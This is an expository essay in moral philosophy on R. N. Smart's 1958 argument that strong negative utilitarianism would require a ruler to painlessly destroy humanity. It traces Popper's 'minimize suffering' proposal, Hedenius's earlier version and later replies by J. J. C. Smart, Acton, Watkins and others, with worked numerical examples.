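# R. N. Smart's 1958 argument that negative utilitarianism would require destroying humanity

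## Popper's proposal to minimize suffering

In 1958 the journal *Mind* published a two-page paper by the British philosopher R. N. (Ninian) Smart, who later became better known as a scholar of religion. Smart argued that if the only moral aim is to minimize suffering, then a ruler able to kill all humans instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. He was replying to Karl Popper, who had proposed in 1945 that ethics should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. How much Smart's argument proves against Popper therefore depends on what Popper had proposed.

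### Forms of utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge an act by its results, and in particular by how much happiness and suffering it leaves in the world. They disagree about how to combine the two. Suppose a town has money for either a festival or a clinic. The festival would leave the townspeople with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, the clinic with 20 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. (Nobody has such units; they stand in for whatever measure a utilitarian would need.)

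| View | The right act | The town's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | The one that leaves the greatest total of happiness minus suffering | The festival, by 90 to 15 |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | The one that leaves the least suffering; happiness has no weight at all | The clinic, because 5 is less than 10 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | The best one on any ranking that gives happiness some weight but suffering more | The festival if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the clinic if it counts twenty times as much |
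| Lexical negative utilitarianism (a weak form) | The one that leaves the least suffering, with happiness counting only to break ties | The clinic, and a clinic with a pleasant garden over an equally good clinic without one |

Used alone, "negative utilitarianism" means the strong form, though terms vary. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord (2013) calls the strong form "absolute" and treats the lexical form as separate from the weak one. He also describes an intermediate view on which happiness can make up for small sufferings, but no amount of happiness can make up for a large enough suffering.

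Ord's examples show how the strong and lexical forms differ. In a utopia without suffering, people are about to lose nearly all their joys and keep only muzak and potatoes. A strong negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss, but a lexical one does, because happiness decides between outcomes with equal suffering, and here there is none either way. If one inhabitant were going to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, however, the lexical negative utilitarian would have to accept muzak and potatoes for everybody if that would prevent the prick.

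### What Popper wrote

*The Open Society and Its Enemies* (Popper, 1945) traces totalitarianism back to Plato and defends democracy against it. Popper, a philosopher of science from Vienna who spent the war years in New Zealand, said he decided to write the book in March 1938, on the day he heard of the invasion of Austria. His proposal to minimize suffering takes up very little of it. Most of what he wrote about the proposal is in two endnotes, and the first volume alone has more than a hundred pages of endnotes.

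Note 6 to chapter 5 lists the three principles that seemed to Popper the most important in a humanitarian and egalitarian ethics. The first is tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant and does not spread intolerance. It includes respect for other people's moral decisions, so long as these do not conflict with tolerance itself. In a 1945 letter to the neurophysiologist John Eccles, quoted in Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, Popper called this kind of tolerance a common denominator that would let people of different moral creeds live together in peace. The third principle is the fight against tyranny, which meant protecting the other principles through laws and institutions rather than relying on the benevolence of whoever holds power.

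The principle that Smart picked out comes between these two. Popper wrote that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or ...". He therefore suggested replacing the utilitarian formula of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all", or, for short, "Minimize suffering". He thought this could become one of the fundamental principles of public policy, but admitted it would not be the only one.

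Popper's reasons are mostly in note 2 to chapter 9. Classical utilitarians had treated happiness and suffering as symmetrical. According to the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, Henry Sidgwick explicitly argued that an increase in happiness has essentially the same value as an equally large reduction in suffering. Popper denied this, writing that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to add to the happiness of someone "who is doing well anyway". He offered this as his opinion and conceded that rational argument could not completely decide the matter.

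Maximizing pleasure also requires placing pleasure and pain on one continuous scale, with pain as the negative part, so that ten units of pleasure cancel ten units of pain. Popper objected that, morally, pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and that one person's pleasure especially cannot outweigh another person's pain. Many people think it wrong to hurt one person merely to please another, but it is much more radical to say that a person's own pleasure never makes up for their own pain. Ord points out that people make such exchanges every day. They go to the gym, or sprint for the bus to reach the theatre on time, and on any usual account of well-being their lives can be better for it.

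Popper wanted unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a food shortage, to be shared as equally as possible. This demand can conflict with minimizing total suffering. Suppose relief workers can either leave one family with 10 units of hunger or spread 12 units evenly over six families. A strong negative utilitarian would let the one family go hungry, while someone who cares about equal shares may well accept the extra 2 units. Popper gave no rule for such a case.

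Popper's last reason is an analogy with science. He held that no amount of favourable evidence establishes a theory as true, but contrary evidence can refute it, so scientists make progress by eliminating false theories. He thought that stating the demands of ethics negatively, as demands to eliminate suffering, would likewise make ethics clearer. The analogy fails as an argument for giving no weight to happiness, because scientists who eliminate false theories still want true ones. *Love, Compassion and Reason in The Open Society and Its Enemies* (Boyer, 2023) describes truth as the common goal of critical discussion as Popper understood it. By the same analogy, a reformer who works only to remove misery may still hope that people end up happy.

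Both notes very probably date from the first edition of 1945, although Smart cited the revised edition of 1952, and Kaufmann (1959) mentions an earlier revised edition, published in one volume in the United States in 1950. In the fourth edition, of 1962, Popper used asterisks to mark material added since 1943. Neither note has them, although he marked additions close by, in note 5 to chapter 5 and note 4 to chapter 9. The missing asterisks are not proof, because Popper warned that he had not marked every addition.

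Neither note contains the phrase "negative utilitarianism". Smart coined it, as Ord says, and used it as the title of his 1958 paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Popper's political philosophy, *Karl Popper*, mistakenly attributes the name to Popper.

### The political purpose

In Chapter 9, Popper attacked what he called Utopian social engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society to a blueprint of the ideal one. He contrasted it with "piecemeal" engineering, as he had already done in the introduction to the first edition. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, watches what happens and makes corrections. The case for working this way is that nobody can foresee all the effects of a change in society, and after changing everything at once nobody can tell which change had which effect.

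A reformer who tries to relieve known miseries has something definite to work on. Popper developed this point in essays that he later collected in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), at least one of which dates from 1948. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him there as saying that "human misery is the most urgent problem of a rational public policy". His examples were poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease. He argued that everyone knows misery from experience, whereas new ways of being happy are theoretical and hard even to form an opinion about, so it is easier to reach political agreement on what to abolish than on what to build.

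Popper also feared what governments do when they pursue happiness. People disagree about what makes a life happy, so a ruler determined to make everybody happy will impose one scale of values on all of them. In note 6 to chapter 5, Popper warned that the principle of maximizing happiness tends to produce "a benevolent dictatorship". Such rulers can also excuse any amount of present misery as necessary for a perfect future, and Popper refused to treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones.

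Popper's proposal is compatible with valuing happiness. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site QuoteProject, he made the fight against avoidable misery an aim of public policy and left the increase of happiness "in the main, to private initiative". Shearmur (1996), in *The Political Thought of Karl Popper*, quotes a more personal version from *The Open Society*, in which fighting suffering is a duty, while caring for other people's happiness is a privilege that belongs among close friends. Friends may press their taste in music on one another because a friendship can end, but citizens cannot get rid of the state in the same way, so the state should largely leave such "higher" values alone. Shearmur adds that Popper understood the relief of suffering broadly enough to include providing higher education. Boyer finds a similar restraint in the feelings Popper appealed to, and argues that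 compassion suits Popper's outlook better than the more demanding Christian ideal of love.

### Which view the notes support

Some of Popper's plainest sentences support the strong form. If suffering is the basis of *all* moral urgency, and pleasure can never outweigh pain, then "Minimize suffering" seems to be a complete rule for choosing between acts, as Smart's argument about the ruler who ends humanity requires. But the same sentences fit the lexical form equally well, because Popper could deny that happiness makes up for suffering and still accept that, of two outcomes with equal suffering, the happier one is better.

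Other wording suggests a weak view, in which suffering outweighs happiness at some exchange rate. Note 6 to chapter 5 also describes the promotion of happiness as "much less urgent" than help for those who suffer, so it may still have some urgency. But saying that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness requires a common scale for both, and Popper had just rejected the utilitarians' scale. Ord, who opposes every form of negative utilitarianism, raises the same difficulty. If the units measure moral importance, a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering by definition, and the weak view is the same as classical utilitarianism. If they measure how much something adds to or takes from a person's own well-being, the weak view forbids some exchanges that everyone involved wants. If suffering counts triple, for instance, it would be wrong to accept 5 units of suffering to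 gain 10 units of happiness.

Popper's central example may not support an asymmetry between suffering and happiness. He compared helping a person who suffers with adding to the happiness of a person who is already doing well, but these people differ in how well off they are as well as in what they would receive. Ord suggests separating the two factors by asking whether people would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Those who would rather help the wretched person care, at least in part, about the worse off and not only about suffering. The view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off is called prioritarianism, and it gives weight to happiness. Popper's notes do not discuss such a case.

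There is good evidence that Popper did not intend minimizing suffering to be the single rule for right action. He set two other principles beside it and added a demand for equal sharing of suffering. In a note to chapter 9, on means and ends, he supposed that capitalism, if it lasted for several generations, would cause more suffering in total than a civil war to end it, and asked whether we may condemn one generation to suffer for the sake of later ones. If that supposition is correct, a strong negative utilitarian has to answer yes. Popper left the question open, but remarked that sacrificing others is very different from sacrificing oneself. R. N. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, later held that Popper was not a utilitarian.

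Ord reaches a similar conclusion partly by describing the three principles as practical ones for public policy. But Popper's note introduced all three as principles of ethics and mentioned public policy only in connection with the formula about suffering. Popper also did not say what should happen when tolerance and the reduction of suffering conflict. If tolerance matters only because intolerance hurts people, the three principles reduce to one, and the strong reading applies again. Popper wrote that suffering is the basis of all moral urgency and admitted that the formula is not the only principle two sentences apart in the same paragraph.

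## Smart's argument, premise by premise

In 1958 Ninian Smart was a lecturer at the University of London who worked mainly on the philosophy of religion. His elder brother Jack, who published as J. J. C. Smart, was the moral philosopher of the family, and people sometimes credit him with Ninian's paper. The bibliography on the Stafforini website, for instance, lists it under J. J. C. Smart.

### The main argument

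*Negative Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1958) opens by quoting Popper's proposal and goes straight to the example of the ruler. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. A ruler controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly.
3. If the ruler does not use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die naturally.
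4. So using the weapon would leave less suffering than not using it.
5. So the ruler has a duty to use it.
6. But using it would be wicked.
7. So the right act is not always the one that leaves the least suffering.

Step 3 assumes very little, because Smart mentions only the people alive on the day of destruction and so needs no forecast about later generations. Later versions often omit this detail. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) restate the argument in terms of suffering in humanity's future, then consider the objection that preventing suffering by preventing people from ever existing may be no gain. They answer that one could restrict the argument to people who already exist, as Smart had done.

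Step 4 assumes that using the weapon leads to no greater suffering, which the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins later disputed on the ground that life might evolve again. Step 5 also doesn't quite follow from step 4. Using the weapon leaves less suffering than doing nothing, but the duty is to choose the best of all the available acts, and the ruler may have others. This gap doesn't matter if we count only human suffering. The weapon would leave none, so another act could at best tie with it, and only by abolishing all human suffering at once.

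Smart also assumed that the theory does not count a painless death as an evil in itself. By suffering he meant something people feel, so someone who dies without feeling anything has not suffered by dying. A theory that counted the frustration of a person's wish to go on living would need a separate argument, and several later critics started from this point.

The last unstated premise, needed to get from step 6 to step 7, is that judging an act wicked counts as evidence against a theory that requires it. Smart wrote that we should "assuredly" regard the act as wicked, and added that a utilitarian might defend this judgment by pointing to the happiness the victims would lose. Strong negative utilitarians would reject that defence, and a determined one could accept the duty in step 5 and reject step 6. David Pearce's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005) offers some support for doing so, although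 Pearce, a leading advocate of negative utilitarianism, admits that almost nobody would be persuaded. Natural selection shaped our moral intuitions to spread our genes, so it is unclear why they should be more reliable than untrained intuitions about physics. Selection would favour horror at the end of humanity whether or not that end would be bad. But natural selection also gave us our aversion to pain, so someone who rejects every intuition with such an origin will have trouble explaining why suffering matters.

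### The argument in numbers

Suppose the future will contain 100 units of suffering and 300 of happiness if humanity survives, and none of either if the ruler uses the weapon.

| View | Humanity survives | The ruler uses the weapon | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 300 − 100 = 200 | 0 | Leave people alive |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | 100 of suffering | No suffering | Use the weapon |
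| Lexical negative utilitarianism | 100 of suffering | No suffering | Use the weapon |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, suffering counting double | 300 − 200 = 100 | 0 | Leave people alive |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, suffering counting five times as much | 300 − 500 = −200 | 0 | Use the weapon |

The lexical view gives the same answer as the strong one because it uses happiness only to break ties, and 100 units of suffering and 0 are not a tie. For the other weak views, let suffering count *w* times as much as happiness. Survival is then worth 300 − 100*w*, which is less than zero, and so worse than destruction, only when *w* is greater than 3. This threshold is the ratio of happiness to suffering in the example. If the future held 900 units of happiness instead of 300, suffering would have to count more than nine times as much as happiness before the weak view required destruction.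 So someone can consistently hold that suffering matters twice as much as happiness and agree with Smart that the ruler would do wrong.

Now suppose that the end causes 5 units of suffering. A strong negative utilitarian compares 5 with 100 and still has to use the weapon, and this would be so unless the suffering caused by the end reached 100. On a weak view, the threshold hardly changes. Destruction is now worth −5*w*, so it is better when 95*w* > 300, or when *w* is above about 3.16.

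Pearce argues that negative utilitarians need not support destruction, because nobody could plan and carry out the end of all sentient life painlessly, and even thinking about such a project would cause distress. That is probably true, but his argument works only if the distress would be greater than all the suffering that the destruction would prevent.

Smart made the end painless so that nobody could attribute the verdict to the pain of dying. Later writers have often described a more brutal end. Knutsson (2019), in *The World Destruction Argument*, quotes Ord's remark that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", and complains that such phrases have made negative utilitarians look like dangerous fanatics. The remark follows from the strong view, provided the violence causes less suffering than it prevents, but it does not describe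 Smart's example.

### A world with one pinprick

Smart's reasoning doesn't depend on how much suffering is at stake, as long as there is some. Pearce imagines a world in which the only unpleasant experience is a pinprick, and asks whether it would really be better if life there had never arisen. Knutsson asks instead about killing everyone, instantly and painlessly, in a world that has become a paradise with perhaps some mild and brief suffering left. If the killing would prevent one unit of suffering but also a million units of happiness, a strong negative utilitarian must still choose it, while a weak one need not unless suffering counts more than a million times as much as happiness.

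The pinprick case is a stronger objection to negative utilitarianism than Smart's own. The happiness in the world clearly makes up for a pinprick, whereas anyone who thinks about torture, or about the hundreds of thousands of people who kill themselves every year, may at least hesitate over whether it makes up for such things.

A negative utilitarian could reply that a pinprick hurts but is not *suffering*, because it lacks the emotional distress of bereavement or torture. Pearce finds this ad hoc, since the fate of the world would then depend on an arbitrary line between mere pain and suffering. Giving happiness some weight also avoids the result, but it abandons the strong view. A negative utilitarian can also protest that the real world is full of horrors and that talk of pinpricks trivializes them. Pearce has some sympathy with this, but doubts that it restores the theory's coherence.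 A rule about what is right in every case must have acceptable implications in the easy cases too.

Pearce's companion case applies the pinprick to classical utilitarianism. All the pleasures and pains in the world balance exactly, and one more pinprick makes the total negative. A classical utilitarian who could end the world would then apparently have to. But this requires pleasure and pain to be balanced already, with, say, 300 units of each, whereas for a strong negative utilitarian a pinprick is enough in any world, however happy.

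### Happiness and the unborn

Smart thought that a utilitarian could explain why the ruler's act is wicked by pointing to the happiness that many of the victims would probably have had. In the example, the ruler gives up 300 units of happiness to prevent 100 of suffering. In a footnote that the main argument does not depend on, Smart added a thought he found harder to fit into utilitarianism. He suggested that conscious experience may be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", an expression he took from South Sea Pidgin. He remarked that the metaphysics of this feeling are odd. He did not say why, but if the ruler uses the weapon, the unborn never exist, so there is nobody to be deprived.

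### Murder, licences and abortion

Smart then turned from destroying the human race to killing individuals. For a strong negative utilitarian, painless killing benefits the victim, who escapes all future suffering. Smart considered the obvious objections that the victim's family would grieve, that they might lose a breadwinner, and that a society without a rule against murder might collapse into chaos and misery.

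Smart answered the objection about grief by saying that mourning out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational. He thought the family should be glad that the dead person need "fear no more the heat of the sun", a line from the dirge in Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. He observed that religious people sometimes come close to this attitude, but only because they believe the dead person is in heaven. This is his weakest reply, because grief hurts whether or not it is rational, and anyone who wants to minimize suffering has to count it. Mourners also miss the person they have lost, which is not irrational.

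Smart thought the other objections show only that the killing would need regulation. The state could issue licences, for instance for painlessly killing small children, much as unwanted kittens are put down, as long as this did not upset the balance of the population. If the licences covered adults, everybody who might be killed next would live in fear, which would count against the scheme. Infants cannot feel this fear, so Smart's own example largely avoids the problem, but their parents' grief would still count against it.

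The ruler's weapon avoids all of these problems because it leaves no mourners, no dependants and no society to collapse. The fanciful example is therefore better evidence against the strong view than the everyday ones, where a negative utilitarian can always point to side effects.

Smart's remaining example was abortion, which he said would be right on negative utilitarian grounds if doctors found a harmless method. Many people see nothing wrong with abortion and will not count this against the theory. But apart from side effects, the theory would make abortion a duty in every pregnancy, even when the parents want the child, because every child will suffer at some time. People on both sides of the abortion debate would reject such a duty.

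He added that painful methods of killing might also be justified, since the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually far outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". This is the same comparison as 5 units against 100. He concluded that negative utilitarianism is unconvincing on any question about cutting life short.

Smart did not argue that negative utilitarianism would oblige every human being to commit suicide, though some summaries of the paper include this claim. The only suicide he mentioned was "racial suicide", by which he apparently meant the human race ending itself. A duty of individual suicide would need a separate argument, because a single death can leave grieving relatives, and a dead person can no longer relieve others' suffering.

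Smart concluded that "positive utilitarianism", which he summed up as "Maximise happiness", does better in these matters and covers many of the same cases as negative utilitarianism. Torture, for example, makes people less happy, so a positive utilitarian already has a reason to prevent it. Smart needed this point only because his slogan doesn't mention suffering. Classical utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness, so they count the pain of torture directly. Smart did not examine the harder question of whether their view handles killing better.

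### The concession about Popper

Towards the end Smart granted that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, who had put two other principles beside the reduction of suffering, one in favour of tolerance and one against tyranny. A ruler who kills everybody could well count as intolerant or tyrannical. The conflict is plainer than Smart suggested, because Popper's principle of tolerance included respect for other people's moral decisions, and such a ruler overrides everyone's. Smart gave three answers to this objection.

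Smart maintained that the companion principles have a fairly straightforward justification and so are not basic in the way that minimizing suffering is. For example, he held that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, even if it is benevolent in one generation. This has some plausibility as a reading of Popper, who wrote that suffering is the basis of all moral urgency. But Smart offered a derivation only for the principle against tyranny, not for tolerance. Even a successful derivation would not show that Popper opposed tyranny *only* because of the misery it causes. A person can believe both that lying generally makes people unhappy and that it is wrong in itself.

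The next answer is the cleverest of the three. If tyranny is bad because of its long-run effects, the objection no longer applies when the tyrant is about to kill everyone, since there will be no long run. The inference is valid, but it depends entirely on the previous answer. Someone who thinks that people have a claim not to live under tyranny, whatever its effects, would regard the killing as the ruler's most tyrannical act.

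As a fallback, Smart argued that even if all three principles are basic, they conflict in this example, and anyone who takes the reduction of suffering seriously should "surely" let it override the others. Popper did not rank the principles, and Smart gives no support for this ranking beyond the word "surely". A doctor can take the relief of pain very seriously and still refuse to operate on a patient who says no. Smart's own example even suggests the opposite ranking, because if using the weapon is wicked, someone who holds all three principles has an excellent reason to let tolerance override the reduction of suffering in this case.

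So none of these answers makes Smart's argument succeed against Popper unless Popper's other principles are based on suffering alone. Smart did not need them against someone whose only basic principle is to minimize suffering.

### Humans and animals

Smart described the weapon as one that destroys the human race, but at the end of the paper he asked whether the benevolent world-exploder would not be the saviour of mankind "and for that matter of the animals too". The two descriptions do not quite match. An explosion that destroys the planet would also kill the animals, but a weapon that kills only humans would leave them alive, and their suffering also counts if the aim is to minimize suffering in general.

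It is then unclear whether destroying humanity would reduce total suffering. Knutsson points out that without humans there would be room for more wild animals, many of which live badly, and nobody left who might one day help them. Suppose that animals suffer 1,000 units if humanity survives and 1,150 if it does not. With the 100 units of human suffering added, the total is 1,100 if humanity survives and 1,150 if it is destroyed, so a strong negative utilitarian has to leave people alive. But destroying humanity would also end farming. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of egg-laying hens in cages at −8 and −7 on a scale from −10 to 10. If the end of farming brought the animals' suffering down to 800, destruction would again be right on this view. Smart can avoid these calculations by supposing that the weapon kills every sentient creature on Earth, and most later versions of the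 argument either do this or leave animals out.

### Hedenius's version of 1955

Arrhenius and Bykvist credit Smart with proposing the argument first, but as Knutsson notes, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a version three years earlier in *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"), a book of essays in Swedish. Hedenius raised it as an objection to his own view. Smart's paper does not mention him.

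According to Petersson's *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* (2009), Hedenius was a utilitarian who counted pleasure, friendship, knowledge and beauty as good in themselves. He also accepted what he called the norm of the weight of evil: some evils are so terrible that no amount of good can outweigh them. His examples included war, extreme poverty and a child tortured to death. Since the world contains such things, he concluded that human life as a whole is bad. He held that we have a duty to abolish a bad thing if we can, provided that this does not worsen the balance of good and evil in the rest of the world. He also thought that nothing has value apart from human beings and their experiences. It follows that anyone who could kill humanity very quickly ought to do it.

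Hedenius thus stated an assumption that Smart left unsaid, that destroying humanity causes nothing worse elsewhere. His view is also less vulnerable to the objection that it would require destroying humanity to prevent a pinprick. If the 100 units of suffering in the earlier example were all toothaches, 300 units of happiness could outweigh them, and Hedenius would let humanity live. If they included one child tortured to death, no amount of happiness would be enough.

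He found his conclusion absurd, writing that it was hard to imagine anything more unreasonable than a duty to blow up himself, his family and all of humanity because life is more evil than good. But he would not give up his pessimism, so he looked for another premise to change. In 1955 he proposed giving past good and evil much less weight than the good and evil of one's own time. Judgments about life then vary from one age to another, and he inferred that we have no right to make ours final by destroying the people who might later disagree. The new weights do not help much by themselves, because children are still tortured now and presumably will be in the future. Respect for the opinions of later people is what blocks the conclusion, and it does so by limiting what we may do to bring about the best results.

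Hedenius returned to the problem in 1982, in a dispute with the philosopher Lars Bergström, and admitted that a view he sympathized with had an absurd consequence. This time he restricted the rule that we should let a bad thing disappear if the universe would be no worse without it. He said that we must not apply the rule to life as a whole, because we cannot bear to apply it consistently. He defended this kind of repair on the general ground that abstract principles have to give way to what we find morally acceptable. Smart relied on the same idea without stating it, but he took the absurd result as grounds for rejecting negative utilitarianism, while Hedenius kept his principles and made an exception for the one case in which they required killing everybody.

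## The first replies, from 1961 to 1989

J. J. C. Smart published *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961) three years after his brother's paper. He revised it for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which the philosopher Bernard Williams argued against utilitarianism. The revised version has a short section on negative utilitarianism that discusses the example of the ruler. The section cites a 1966 edition of *The Open Society*, so he must have changed at least that reference after 1961. The rest of the section may date from the first edition.

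### J. J. C. Smart on the example and on Popper

J. J. C. Smart agreed that negative utilitarianism has the consequence his brother described. He thought that anyone whose only ultimate principle is to minimize misery should approve of a "tyrannical but benevolent world exploder", who would prevent "infinite future misery". "Infinite" is an overstatement, since he assumed a few pages later that all sentient life on Earth will eventually die out.

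He doubted that many people would accept the theory once they saw this, but he did not claim to have refuted it. He allowed that someone might find the principle attractive enough to accept it despite its consequences. In his view, ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so an argument can make people see what a principle involves but cannot prove it.

He also asked what should count as suffering, and insisted that it must involve actual pain. Otherwise any gain in happiness could count as removing some unhappiness. For example, people found universities partly for the happiness of understanding the world, but one could also call this removing the unhappiness of ignorance. Minimizing unhappiness would then be hard to tell apart from maximizing happiness.

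The ruler would still be a problem for the negative utilitarian under this wider definition. Suppose two people could each have 10 units of happiness but actually have 6 and 8, a total shortfall of 6. Each unit of happiness they gain reduces the shortfall by one, so maximizing happiness and minimizing the shortfall require the same actions as long as both people live. But killing them would eliminate the shortfall along with all 14 units of happiness. A negative utilitarian who counted every shortfall as suffering would therefore have a reason to kill even people who never feel pain.

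The brothers drew opposite conclusions about Popper from the same example. R. N. Smart had tried to derive Popper's principle against tyranny from the duty to minimize suffering. J. J. C. Smart found it hard to see how Popper could have derived the principle from that duty, since minimizing suffering favours the tyrant in the example and the principle opposes tyrants. He concluded that Popper was probably not a utilitarian at all. His is the better argument if Popper meant the principle to hold without exception. If Popper meant it only as a rule that usually prevents misery, a negative utilitarian could accept it and make an exception for this tyrant.

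J. J. C. Smart was more definite in a 1989 chapter for a volume honouring Watkins. The chapter has the same title as his brother's paper, *Negative Utilitarianism*. In it he appealed to the principle of charity, by which readers should interpret an author in the way that makes the best sense. He added that if Popper had been a negative utilitarian, he would have been "a singularly muddle headed one". Charity helps to settle what Popper believed, but it does not defend anyone who holds the principle that R. N. Smart attacked.

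J. J. C. Smart kept part of Popper's proposal as a rule of thumb that we should worry about removing misery rather than promoting happiness. He argued that in most cases we can do most for other people this way, and that it is easier to agree on miseries than on goods. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a simple game, but both would prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache. Popper had given much the same political reason.

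Fricke (2002) points out in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Various Versions of Negative Utilitarianism") that a practical priority of this kind belongs within classical utilitarianism and is not a rival theory. Classical utilitarians drop the rule whenever following it would do less good, as in the ruler's case.

### Acton on eliminating and reducing

H. B. Acton replied to Smart in *Symposium: Negative Utilitarianism* (Acton and Watkins, 1963), published by the Aristotelian Society. He objected that eliminating suffering is not the same as reducing it, or as arriving at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Only this last aim seemed to him a plausible substitute for ordinary utilitarianism, and he suggested that the ruler in Smart's argument would be making a terrible mistake by confusing it with eliminating suffering.

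J. J. C. Smart answered in 1989 that eliminating suffering is surely a case of reducing it, and for a negative utilitarian the best case. He compared Acton to someone who says that zero is not a number. He seems right, since if the ruler can reduce suffering from 100 units to either 1 or 0, then 0 is the least amount. Under a rule that favoured reduction but not elimination, a doctor who could cure a headache completely would have to leave a little of it. Popper's wording does not support Acton either, since R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* quotes him as demanding "the elimination of suffering".

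Acton may have had something better in mind, since the words "for all" suggest that there should still be people for whom life has become less painful, and after the explosion there are none. But R. N. Smart's argument concerns people who are already alive, and each of them would suffer less over a whole life if it ended painlessly today. To block the argument, Acton would have to say that making a person's life less painful counts only if the person survives. That would give survival a value of its own, which it does not have under strong negative utilitarianism.

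Besides the ruler, Acton and Watkins seem to have discussed the urgency of helping people in pain and the difference between inflicting harm and relieving existing suffering, according to an AI-generated abstract on the Stafforini website. The abstract also mentions a modified principle that puts relieving suffering before increasing happiness, but it does not separate the two men's views. A ban on inflicting harm would stop the ruler only if a painless death is a harm, which the strong view denies.

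### Watkins on the return of life

Watkins described himself as "a sort of negative utilitarian". J. J. C. Smart wrote that both speakers rejected the doctrine his brother had found in Popper, so Watkins presumably gave suffering priority without making it the only thing that matters. He replied to the example that even if all life were destroyed, living matter "might emerge from the slime once more" and evolution might begin again, perhaps with more pain than humanity's survival would have involved. The ruler would therefore have to destroy the possibility of life, which Watkins liked to think is beyond human power.

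J. J. C. Smart thought utilitarians can usually assume that the remote effects of an act fade away like ripples on a pond, but he had already made an exception for someone in a position to end all human life. Watkins was therefore entitled to look hundreds of millions of years ahead.

How far his reply succeeds depends on the numbers. Suppose, as before, that the future contains 100 units of suffering if humanity survives. If the ruler uses the weapon, there is some chance that new life will evolve and suffer 2,000 units. Multiplying the chance by the amount gives the expected suffering:

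| Chance that life evolves again | Expected suffering if the ruler uses the weapon | Suffering if humanity survives | Right act for a strong negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 100 | Use the weapon |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 10% | 200 | 100 | Leave people alive |

So destruction is wrong if the chance of new life is 10%, but not if it is 1%. But the table favours Watkins because it leaves out any new life that might evolve if the ruler did nothing. Humanity will die out eventually, and life might evolve again after that too. If the chance of new life is 10% with the weapon and 6% without it, the expected suffering is 200 units with the weapon and 220 without it (100 units of human suffering plus 6% of 2,000), so the ruler has to use the weapon. Watkins needed to show that destruction would cause more suffering than it prevents, and he cannot do so merely by pointing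 out that new life might evolve.

J. J. C. Smart gave several answers in 1989. He noted that some experts thought higher forms of life had depended on many lucky accidents, in which case sentient creatures would be very unlikely to evolve again. His brother, R. N. Smart, had also written of a world-*exploder*, and J. J. C. Smart thought an explosion would destroy all life on Earth. There might still be sentient beings near distant stars whom the ruler could not reach, but the ruler's duty would only be to minimize suffering as far as possible. Similarly, a doctor who cannot abolish disease may still have a duty to treat a patient. This answers Watkins's claim that the ruler would have to destroy the very possibility of life.

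He also suggested that the ruler could at least secure hundreds of millions of years without pain. This is less convincing, because later suffering hurts just as much. A delay helps only if it reduces total suffering, for instance because the Earth becomes uninhabitable before the new creatures have suffered for long.

Watkins found a gap in the original argument, but it closes if we also assume that no sentient life will ever evolve again. The strong negative utilitarian must then still approve of the killing, because Watkins changed only the facts of the case, not the theory. His reason for sparing humanity is also strange, since it is that the effect of killing everyone might not last.

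Such replies matter more for what a real negative utilitarian should do, since nobody can be sure what would follow the end of humanity. Knutsson notes that if humanity survives, it might one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, but it might also spread suffering by colonizing space.

To get a different verdict on the case as R. N. Smart described it, a negative utilitarian has to change the theory. Fricke tries one way of doing so. He lets a person's happiness make up for that person's own suffering, but not for anyone else's, and asks us to minimize whatever suffering remains uncompensated. Suppose that humanity consists of three people:

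| Person | Future happiness | Future suffering | Uncompensated suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben | 140 | 40 | 0 |
| Carla | 10 | 30 | 20 |

If everyone were like Anna and Ben, the ruler would have no reason to use the weapon, so the modified theory improves on the strong view. But if the weapon is the only way to prevent Carla's 20 units, the ruler still has to kill all three. Fricke recognizes that his theory would require killing happy beings in such cases. It avoids R. N. Smart's conclusion only if nobody's suffering outweighs their own happiness, or if the ruler has another way to help those whose suffering does.

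### Objections and attractions in the 1970s

Philosophers in the 1970s also discussed implications of negative utilitarianism other than killing. Fricke cites A. D. M. Walker, who wrote about the theory in *Mind* in 1974, as an example of a philosopher attracted by its modest demands. Unlike classical utilitarianism, strong negative utilitarianism does not require people to keep adding to the happiness of those who are already doing well.

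This modesty is limited, because a negative utilitarian must keep working to reduce suffering as long as anyone suffers. Shearmur makes a related complaint about Popper's proposal. He thinks it utterly reasonable for people to spend a pay rise on a bicycle for a nephew, or on recordings of Beethoven's symphonies, rather than on relieving suffering. Someone whose only duty is to minimize suffering could seldom justify either purchase. Nor is the theory modest in Smart's case, where it would require a ruler to kill everybody.

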